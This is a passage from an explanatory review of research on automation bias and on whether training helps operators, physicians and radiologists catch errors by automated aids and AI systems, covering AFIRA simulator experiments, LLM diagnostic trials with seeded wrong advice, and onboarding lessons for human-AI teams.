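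Clinicians who disagree with an AI can't always get a second opinion or another scan, and Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) call such disagreement a particularly thorny issue in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. Agreement can also be misleading, because a loan officer and a program that both rely on the same faulty credit record may agree on the wrong decision. The officer would have to check a payslip or a bank statement to discover the error.

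The zone also depends on the operator. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* tested a system for detecting a missing connection between the two halves of a fetus's brain. The AI alone was about 97% accurate, junior clinicians 90.1% and senior clinicians 96.8%. When the researchers combined the AI's score with the clinician's, they gave the AI a weight of 70% for juniors and 50% for seniors. If training followed the same logic, juniors would learn to defer to the same system more often than seniors.

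The main practical difficulty with the calibration view is that, to know which zone applies, an employer has to measure how accurate its operators and its system are on its own cases, and measure again when either changes. The advice to seek more evidence is also of little use to operators who have only seconds, such as the Ford driver in San Antonio, who could not have asked for a second opinion. For drivers, calibration would mostly mean knowing the conditions in which the car is likely to fail, which AVSC's classroom course already covers.

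### Where the views are compatible

On the exposure view, operators become less complacent when they experience failures. This could be true even if no training fully prevents automation bias. If both are true, an employer should train its operators and also redesign the system.

Exposure can also help calibrate trainees' trust in the system, provided that they see correct outputs as well as wrong ones and the instructor points out needless overrides as well as missed errors. AVSC's syllabus already does some of this, because trainees see how the car normally behaves before the instructors inject faults. An exercise in which nearly every output is wrong would probably teach trainees to reject everything.

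Some researchers pursue calibration through design. Sheikh and Alizai call the goal "trust calibration", meaning that people match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the AI's recommendations. They tested whether a behavioural nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, would reduce automation bias in 72 physicians already trained in AI.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that combines elements of all three views. They argue that a clinician's oversight protects patients only if she has knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A course can provide the knowledge and some of the ability, but the employer has to provide the time and the authority. The pharmacist with 200 prescriptions would lack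 the time however well she was trained.

### Where they disagree

The remaining disagreements come down to five questions that experiments or workplace data could answer.

1. Does exposure to failures change how much operators check? Supporters of the exposure view expect it to. On the design view, the effect should shrink when other tasks compete for attention, so a fair test has to keep the operators busy. Researchers should also record which information operators look at, because an operator can reject a wrong recommendation without having checked it.

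2. Does instruction improve error detection? The trial in Pakistan cannot settle this, because all 44 physicians took the course, as Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, points out. A better test would include physicians without the course and also count how often each group rejected correct advice.

3. Does practice transfer, and does it last? Transfer is the use of a trained skill in a situation that differs from the practice. Supporters of the exposure view expect varied practice to transfer better than predictable practice. Even if it does, operators may lose the benefit after months in which the system works well, so researchers would have to test them again much later, with a failure they do not expect.

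4. Do incidents fall? Answering this question requires counts of incidents from workplaces, with an untrained comparison group.

5. Does design do better than training? To find out, researchers could give one group of operators a course and another a redesigned system, and then test both on the same failures. A third group could get both. Sheikh and Alizai's trial is a different kind of test, because all of their physicians had already had training. It can show whether a nudge adds something to a course, but not whether it could replace one.

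## Does meeting failures in training make operators check more?

On the exposure view, operators who have met failures in training should check the system more at work. Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and his colleagues tested this in a series of laboratory experiments, keeping participants busy and recording what they looked at. The experiments used conventional automation, and most participants were engineering students, not professional operators.

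### The simulated control room

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three versions of a decision aid called AFIRA. Participants supervised a space capsule's life-support system, simulated on a computer by a program called AutoCAMS. The system normally regulated oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically. Occasionally a valve leaked or stuck, or a sensor broke. A red alarm then came on, and AFIRA displayed a diagnosis. One version gave only the diagnosis, one also listed the steps for dealing with the fault, and one carried out those steps itself once the participant agreed.

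A repair takes 60 seconds. If the diagnosis is wrong, the alarm stays red and the participant has to keep the capsule stable by hand until the right repair is complete. Participants therefore soon discover a mistake, unlike a physician who accepts a chatbot's wrong diagnosis and may never see the patient again.

Participants can also check a diagnosis before accepting it, because each fault has its own symptoms. The tank levels, flow rates and graphs of past values are hidden until they click on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. Checking takes time away from this other work, as it does for the pharmacist with 200 prescriptions.

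The researchers used the clicks to measure complacency directly. For every fault, they worked out in advance which readings a person needs to confirm or refute the diagnosis, then calculated what share of those readings each participant opened before ordering a repair. The simplest faults require two readings, and the hardest also require two interventions in the system to see how it reacts.

This measure is strict because it counts every incomplete check as complacency, even if the aid has been right all day and other tasks are waiting. It also depends on which readings the researchers include. In one experiment, participants opened fewer of the potentially useful readings over time but kept opening more than 90% of those they needed. Counting all the potentially useful readings would have made them look increasingly complacent, when they had mostly learned to check efficiently.

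### False diagnoses during training

The group's first training experiment had 24 participants. The researchers told all of them that AFIRA could fail, but only some also saw it give false diagnoses during training. In the test, AFIRA worked properly for a while and then gave a false diagnosis.

Participants who had encountered false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, according to Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's summary in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. The experience therefore seems to have improved checking more than the warning alone did, although some participants still checked incompletely.

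The effect on commission errors is less certain. Five participants (about 21%) accepted the false diagnosis in the test. Manzey and colleagues report that people who made this error had generally checked too little, and that only a minority of those who had checked everything made it. This suggests that more checking should lead to fewer errors. But with only five errors and 12 people in each group, the difference between the groups would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had occurred in the same group. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that exposure to failures changes checking than that it prevents errors.

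The comparison group's practice may also have affected the result. Singh, Tiwari and Singh had 120 people who were not pilots operate a flight simulation and look for malfunctions in the automation. Participants became more complacent when the automation was constantly highly reliable. If flawless practice has the same effect in AutoCAMS, part of the difference between the groups arose because the comparison group learned to check less. In that case, employers should be wary of introducing a new system with a demonstration in which everything works.

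### One failure at the start of work

A later experiment with 88 engineering students tested how long the effect of a single failure lasts. The students first learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test. They then practised briefly with AFIRA, which was always right, and the researchers warned them to check it anyway.

AFIRA gave half of the students a false diagnosis for their first fault, at the start of the working session rather than in training. It then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, depending on the group, before a final false one. The researchers assigned the students to groups at random and let them all believe the session would last longer than it did, so nobody could expect the final failure.

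Students' trust fell sharply after the early failure, then recovered slowly as AFIRA went on giving correct diagnoses. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey estimate in *Misuse of automation* that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for the one false one. Yet students who had met an early failure checked more throughout the longer sessions, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others. This suggests that the lesson lasted, although a trust questionnaire alone would have implied that it was wearing off.

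A difference of 5.4 percentage points per reading can grow over a whole diagnosis, which requires several readings. If a diagnosis takes three readings, and a student opens each with the same probability, independently of the others, she completes the whole check 78% of the time at 92.0% per reading (0.92³) and 92% of the time at 97.4%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because a few people probably account for many of the skipped readings.

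The number of students who accepted the final false diagnosis also differed:

| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | No early failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Overall, the early failure reduced commission errors from about 20% to 4.5%. This reduction is large but uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 29 percentage points.

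Nearly all of the reduction also comes from the short sessions. In the longer sessions, after 20 correct diagnoses, two students with an early failure made the error, compared with three without one, even though the researchers had found better checking in these sessions. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but the numbers are too small to show whether the protection fades or lasts, even over the two hours of the longer session.

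The early failure did not make students significantly slower to accept or reject a diagnosis. This is encouraging because slower decisions might lead a busy operator to neglect other tasks. However, the researchers did not compare how often the groups rejected correct diagnoses, which matters for the calibration view.

### Operators who look without taking in what they see

An operator can open all the necessary readings and still miss a contradiction. Manzey and colleagues found this in an experiment with 56 engineering students. Three groups of 14 worked with different versions of AFIRA, and a fourth diagnosed faults without it. After 18 correct diagnoses over three blocks of work, AFIRA gave its first false one.

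Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the false diagnosis. Without the aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially difficult. The error was about equally common with all three versions of the aid.

Only 7 of the 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed and accepted the false diagnosis anyway. Judging by the timing of their clicks, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when AFIRA was right, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

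In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA and accepted its diagnosis anyway, without giving a clear reason.

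Three of the four students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow was normal, although it was much too low. By contrast, 73 of the 77 students who had caught the error recalled all the readings they had checked. Manzey and colleagues call it "looking-but-not-seeing" when a student still performs the check but no longer pays attention to the result.

The three students might instead have read the nitrogen flow correctly and later misremembered it as normal, because AFIRA's false diagnosis implied a normal flow. A questionnaire of only four people cannot rule this out, although the timing data from the earlier experiment support the researchers' interpretation.

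Failure-exposure training may increase the number of checks without preventing errors. Suppose a pharmacist starts opening every patient's chart after a training exercise that included wrong AI recommendations. After a few weeks, she may routinely open the chart, glance at the kidney results and confirm the prescription. The hospital's computer would record a complete check even if she had not taken in the results. An exercise that made her state the results, or predict them before opening the chart, would test whether she was paying attention.

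Operators are also more likely to skip a check if it takes effort. In the experiment with 56 students, they completed 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. The students whose aid carried out repairs by itself were the most likely to skip the steps that required them to intervene in the system. A course can stress that these steps matter, but the steps will still take time.

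### Whether one kind of failure prepares operators for another

AFIRA can fail by giving a false diagnosis or by raising no alarm when there is a fault. An operator can discover the second kind of failure only by checking the readings while the system appears to be working normally.

In the first training experiment, experiencing false diagnoses led participants to check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to look at the system more often when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues then ran the opposite test, in which trainees experienced missed alarms.

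Twenty-four engineering students trained with AFIRA, one of whom was later excluded for not following instructions. All were told that AFIRA could fail. For half, AFIRA also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how well they had detected the faults. The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

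| Result in the test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

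The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm. At the second, the other group made almost as few, perhaps because it had now met a missed alarm too. This is further evidence that a single failure can change behaviour. It also suggests that training is most valuable before operators meet their first real failure, which may be fatal in an aircraft or a chemical plant.

Missed alarms did not lead participants to check AFIRA's diagnoses more. About three quarters of both groups accepted the false diagnosis, although every participant had already experienced two missed alarms in the same session. They had good reason to doubt AFIRA, but they apparently doubted only its alarm.

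Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in judging each function separately, because an operator who stops trusting a whole system after one part fails will reject a lot of good advice. The drawback is that the students did not infer from one weakness that there might be another. Earlier experiments by Muir and Moray, which the paper cites, found that distrust could spread from one function to others, so operators may not always judge them separately.

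A later simulation experiment with 45 people produced a similar pattern after a longer interval. Participants trained for three and a half hours with a system that was fully reliable, sometimes gave false diagnoses, or sometimes missed faults. A week later, they all faced both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system gave a false diagnosis. False diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did, so an employer that could train operators on only one kind of failure would have reason to choose false diagnoses.

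Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every main function of a system and the ways in which it can fail. For AVSC's test drivers, this would mean practising both with faults that the software reports and with obstacles that it does not detect. A chatbot's functions are harder to separate, because it may invent a symptom, overlook a test result and recommend the wrong dose in the same paragraph. Physicians might treat these errors as one weakness and become more careful about all of them, or they might look only for the kind they had practised. Experiments with AutoCAMS cannot show which is more likely, because it displays its alarm and its diagnosis as separate functions.

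### Students and pilots who learned about automation bias

In the United States, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tried to reduce the same errors by instruction. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft, following a moving target with a joystick, watching four gauges and reporting when they passed points on a map. The automated aid, which was also conventional, announced what needed doing. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were, so students had no reason to believe the aid when they saw a conflict.

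An experiment with 80 students measured how much the aid itself contributed to the errors. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with 84. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka also found that students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them. This fits the view that exposure to failures makes people check more, but the cause may run the other way, because students who check the gauges will discover more wrong instructions.

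The training experiment had 144 students, a third of whom flew alone and the rest in two-person crews. Some individuals and crews were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. The remaining ones were also told that they must, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. During the flights, the aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events.

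Crews who had learned about the errors still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews told only that they must verify and 3.84 for crews told that they could. Teaching crews about the errors therefore reduced commission errors by about a third compared with telling them that they could verify, the usual instruction. Adding a second crew member did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen.

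The instruction had no effect on omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported. (One earlier summary of the research wrongly credits the training with reducing them.) The result again suggests that training against one type of error may do little against another, even when the instructor explains both. A wrong instruction from the system gives the operator something to check, but to catch an unannounced event she has to keep watching when nothing prompts her to.

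Professional pilots, all flying in crews of two, took part in a parallel experiment. Automation bias persisted despite their training in verifying the automation, and the researchers reported an improvement from instruction only for the students. The best predictors of the pilots' performance were how they had done on a control flight and how important each event was. Some pilots also responded to a false engine-fire warning and later recalled signs of a fire that had never appeared.

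Pilots may have habits that a short briefing cannot change, which would be consistent with the finding that both experts and beginners show automation bias. But the two experiments used different simulators, and the pilots had no comparison group of people flying alone, so the results do not show that pilots are harder to train than students. Still, success with students is not enough evidence for introducing the same course at an airline.

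Neither experiment tested failure-exposure training. The students received wrong instructions during their flights, but Skitka mentions performance feedback only for practice runs. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. Exposure may work only if operators find out that the system has misled them.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Training reduced automation bias in these experiments but did not eliminate it. Missed alarms in training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm in the test, and instruction about automation bias reduced students' commission errors. The experiment with an early failure is consistent with this, although the failure happened at work and not in a course. Some participants in each experiment still accepted wrong advice or missed an unannounced fault. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims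 that training cannot prevent automation bias, which is true if "prevent" means eliminate, but the results contradict the claim if it means that training makes no difference.

Manzey co-wrote the review and the paper on the later experiment. In 2012, he and his colleagues concluded that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure" against automation bias.

All of these participants worked with conventional automation, so the effect may be larger or smaller with AI. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested AI advice with participants who used a dashboard to choose between job applicants. Those who had heard about possible system errors checked more and had a higher opinion of their own decisions. A reminder that they were responsible for the decision did not increase checking. People who checked more also tended to select more suitable applicants,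 but this is a correlation, and conscientious people may do both.

Kupfer and colleagues tested the effect of giving people information about errors, which the comparison groups in Berlin had already received. To test exposure to errors as the Berlin experiments did, researchers would warn every recruiter that the AI makes mistakes, but have only half of them practise on wrong recommendations and see afterwards which ones they had accepted. The test would have to include kinds of error that had not come up in practice, because the AutoCAMS results give little reason to expect that recruiters who have learned to spot an overrated applicant will also notice a good one the AI has left off the list.

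## Does instruction about AI errors help people catch them?

Courses on AI errors differ in how much they teach about the system the trainees will use. General instruction teaches people that AI can be wrong and that they should verify its output. System-specific instruction teaches them where one system tends to fail. For example, they might learn that a program for finding traffic lights does badly on images with only a few traffic lights.

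*Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for doctors training in internal medicine. The doctors hear an introduction, put questions to a language model, then compare and discuss the answers. The aims include recognising the limits and biases of AI, and checking its output more closely when a decision carries more risk. This general advice applies to any chatbot, so it doesn't go out of date when the product changes. But a doctor can't learn from it which of her questions the chatbot is likely to get wrong, so she has to check every answer or guess which ones to check.

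Two earlier experiments provide some evidence that general instruction helps. Teaching student crews about automation bias reduced their commission errors, and Kupfer and colleagues found that people who had been told the system could make errors checked its advice more. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, but two trials in Pakistan did, with physicians who had taken courses on AI.

### Trained physicians with and without a chatbot

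The earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. After the training, the researchers randomly assigned 60 licensed physicians to have access to either a language model and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Experts graded the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

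Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% per case and those without it 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% CI 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. However, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Some physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, which would be under-reliance, or failed to ask for the information they needed. A course that only urged physicians to be more sceptical could make under-reliance worse.

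The researchers conclude that the result underlines the need for AI education. But both groups had taken the training, so the 27.5-point difference between them measures the effect of having the model, not of the training.

Physicians gained more from AI in the Pakistan trial than in another trial, but the difference does not necessarily show that the course helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Goh and colleagues, which did not test training. In it, 50 physicians worked on complex cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The adjusted gain from access was 2 points, about an eighth of the 16 points that separated GPT-4 from physicians with conventional resources. Physicians in the Pakistan trial gained 27.5 of about 39 points, or roughly 70%.

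This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the course, because the trials also differed in their participants and in how well physicians did without AI. Physicians without AI scored 42.6% in the Pakistan trial and 74% in the other, so those in Pakistan had far more to gain.

### Wrong advice in three of six cases

The trial with seeded errors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, followed in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 22 of the 44 physicians ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations and the other 22 a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

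| | Unmodified advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received unmodified advice. If both groups chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time in those cases, the whole loss came from the other three, where the physicians given flawed advice would have been right about 62% of the time (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). On this estimate they still got most of the misleading cases right, some of them presumably without having looked at ChatGPT's advice. But a fall from about 90% to 62% would be serious in a clinic.

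The test may also have been easier than real work, because half of the recommendations were wrong. A single wrong answer in a week of correct ones might be easier to miss, like the rare hazards in the road-scene experiments.

The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice after such a course, but not whether the course made them less vulnerable, as Sánchez also notes. The course nearly halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, made no difference if they would have lost 14, and did harm if they would have lost only 8, perhaps by making physicians overconfident. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's protocol, gives the aim as measuring automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT, not evaluating the course.

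To evaluate the course, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each given either sound or flawed advice. They would also need more than 22 physicians in each group. The loss of 14.0 points has a margin of error of about 5.7 points either way. With 22 physicians per group and the same spread of scores, the difference between two such losses would have a margin of about 8 points (5.7 × √2), so the study could easily miss the effect of a course that reduced the loss from 20 points to 14.

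The trial also had no group working without AI, so nobody can say whether a chatbot that is wrong half the time is worse than no chatbot. In the earlier trial, physicians without a model scored 42.6%, far below the 73.3% scored by those given flawed advice in this one, but the earlier trial's cases may have been harder and its physicians less able.

Later research has not supplied the untrained group, since Sheikh and Alizai also enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

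*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* has the same limitation. After an introductory lecture, 185 medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. The students with the lowest initial accuracy benefited most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to improve. Because every student heard the lecture, the study can't show how many bad changes it prevented, if any.

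### Whether wrong advice from a colleague would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the trial with seeded errors for a different reason. They argue that wrong information from any source would have lowered the physicians' scores, so the result does not necessarily show automation bias.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, but some believed it came from an AI system and others from a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent, which is some evidence that trusting wrong advice is not a problem specific to AI. The trial in Pakistan did not include wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook, so it can't show that physicians trust chatbots in particular too much. Its main outcomes also measure accuracy, not how much the physicians searched for information themselves. A physician who checks ChatGPT's answer against a textbook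 and still gets the diagnosis wrong has made an error, but not because of automation bias.

The objection is therefore a sound criticism of the explanation, but it matters less for safety. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if a colleague would have misled the physician just as easily. A physician might also ask a colleague about one patient a day and a chatbot about all of them, so the same susceptibility could lead to many more errors.

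If physicians judge human and AI advice equally badly, a course about chatbots may be too narrow. They might benefit more from practice in checking any second opinion against the patient's symptoms and test results.

The objection is also harder to apply to omission errors, because a program that fails to mark a tumour gives the radiologist no false statement to believe. Experiments with mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, have tested both kinds of failure and have included very experienced readers.

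### How far expertise protects radiologists

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed that it came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports how accuracy fell when the suggestion was wrong:

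| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may be a different size in a clinic, since 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the study were wrong and no patient depended on the result.

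Experience protected readers better in a study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested readers on scans in which the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study had only nine readers, so a few unusually cautious or confident people could have produced much of this pattern.

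A mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found no significant difference between readers with more and less experience. The radiologists had a 78% chance of a correct diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was correct, and a 72% chance of an incorrect diagnosis when it was incorrect. Neither explanations of the AI's output nor attitudinal priming, an attempt to influence people's attitude to AI before they use it, significantly changed the number of errors. Priming is the closest thing to general instruction in these mammography experiments, but a pilot can easily miss a modest effect.

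The results may be mixed because the systems gave different kinds of advice. The AI in the aneurysm study marked a spot on the scan, which a specialist can inspect and dismiss. A suggested BI-RADS rating is a conclusion about the whole image, so checking it means doing most of the reading again.

An eye-tracking study published in July 2026 fits this explanation. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

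The false marks did not mislead the readers. Their median specificity, the share of those healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% with AI. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked one normal mammogram in the first round, but only two did so with AI. The AI had marked three areas on it with low suspicion scores (35, 35 and 10 out of 100), which may have reassured the readers.

The median share of AI-missed cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, equivalent to a drop from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. In both sets of cases, readers judged fewer images suspicious when they had AI, which is good for healthy women but dangerous for those with a tumour the AI has missed.

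The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. They may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it, like the students in Berlin who opened the right readings without taking them in. But the study was small, and every reader worked without AI first, so something else could have changed in the six weeks before they used it.

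In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna calls for raising radiologists' awareness of automation bias, AuntMinnie reports. Awareness might prompt radiologists to search unmarked areas more carefully, but the study did not test this, and the students in Skitka's study did not make fewer omission errors after learning about them.

### The origin of the 56% figure

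Hu, Du and colleagues (2026) claim in *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* that medical students identified AI errors with an accuracy of only 56% even after specific training. The study they cite did not train anybody to recognise AI errors, so it does not show that such training fails.

In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025), final-year students at Imperial College London judged ten answers that GPT-3.5 had given to old exam questions. Five of the answers were wrong. The students did this during a revision lecture in January 2024, and the results cover 148 who agreed to take part. Only 5% knew the concept of clinical prompt engineering.

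Nor does the 56% measure how many errors the students caught. For each of the ten questions, Waldock and colleagues calculated the share of students who judged GPT-3.5's answer correctly. The median was 61%, and it fell to 56% when they excluded students who gave a vague or inaccurate reason. Both figures combine right and wrong answers from GPT-3.5. The results for the individual questions allow a separation:

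| GPT-3.5's answer | Share of students who judged it correctly, by question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (five questions) | 59%, 63%, 71%, 80%, 83% | 71% |
| Right (five questions) | 47%, 56%, 57%, 59%, 64% | 57% |

The students were better at recognising wrong answers than at accepting right ones. More than four in ten rejected a typical correct answer. A course that made them more suspicious would probably have increased these rejections, which is the danger supporters of the calibration view describe.

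Even these figures are rough, because the share of students who responded fell from 98% on one question to 59% on another, and those who kept answering may have been more confident. The students also knew that their task was to judge whether the answers were right, whereas a busy doctor has other tasks to do at the same time.

The accurate reasons students gave for their judgements drew on medical knowledge. Of these reasons, 62% referred to a specific pathology test, 24% to a blood marker and 14% to a symptom. Students also named pathology teaching and interactive case-based sessions as the most useful preparation. This suggests that doctors who don't know the medicine will struggle to spot a wrong answer, however well they understand chatbots. It doesn't show that medical teaching works better than a course on AI errors, because the students had not taken one.

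### How researchers find and teach a system's weak spots

Even experts may be unable to discover where a system fails. For example, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Clinicians see alerts for one patient at a time, so they could not easily work out these rates. Somebody with data on many cases has to find the weaknesses before an instructor can teach operators about them.

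Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to do this largely automatically. Their main test used blurred road images, in which participants had to decide whether there was a traffic light. The AI gave its own answer, drew a box around any light it had found and displayed its confidence. The method works as follows:

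1. Record what people do. Twenty-five participants judged images first alone and then with the AI. For each image, the researchers could then compare the correct answer with the AI's and the person's, and see whether people had chosen to use the AI's.
2. Label each image with the better choice. The label is "use the AI" if the person alone was wrong and the AI was right, and otherwise "ignore the AI".
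3. Arrange the images by similarity. A model called CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content end up close together.
4. Search for regions, which are groups of neighbouring images where a single rule would improve on people's existing habits. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and most of its images should have the same label. The algorithm adds one region at a time.
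5. Describe each region in words. A language model receives captions for 15 images inside the region and 5 outside it, and writes a description that separates them.
6. Correct the description. The algorithm finds the image outside the region that fits the description best and the image inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and asks for a new description, then repeats the process.

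In one case, the first description was of a highway at night in various weather conditions. It did not mention that the road was empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The algorithm then found a caption for a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds of corrections, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway.

The search in step 4 looks for the largest gain, which is the sum over all images in a region of

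(error under people's existing habits) − (error under the proposed rule).

Suppose a region has 100 images. People using the AI in their usual way get 70 right, but would get 88 right if they always accepted its answer. That gain of 18 makes the region worth a lesson. If people already accept all its answers there, the gain is zero, even though the AI still makes 12 mistakes. The method therefore teaches people where they misjudge the AI, which is not always where the AI makes the most errors.

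Trainees first receive a "human-AI card", a summary of what the AI does and how accurate it is. The card for the road images listed the AI's accuracy as 78% overall, 90% for images with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. Trainees then take a lesson for each region. They judge an image, with the AI's answer available, and learn whether their answer and the AI's were right. Next, they see the description of the region, the rule to follow, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and more images from it. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

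Mozannar and two colleagues had previously let trainees work out the descriptions themselves. Only half the trainees did so accurately, and those who did performed significantly better. That is why trainees were later given the descriptions.

### Better results on road images, but not on exam questions

For the road images, Mozannar and colleagues compared groups of 50 paid online participants, each of whom judged 20 images per condition. They also tried the method on multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. The accuracy in each condition was:

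| Condition | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons plus on-screen recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| On-screen recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice and feedback without rules | 80.4% | Not tested |

The lessons raised accuracy on the road images by 5.4 percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 9.2) compared with using the AI without them. The gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). Participants who had no lessons had also seen the human-AI card, so the gain was in addition to any effect of general information about the AI's accuracy.

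It is less certain that the rules caused the gain. The group in the last row of the table practised on images from regions that another algorithm had found, and received feedback but no descriptions or rules. This group did not improve significantly, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that familiarity with the task does not explain the result. But the group with the full lessons did only 2.2 points better, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, so practice with feedback may have produced much of the improvement.

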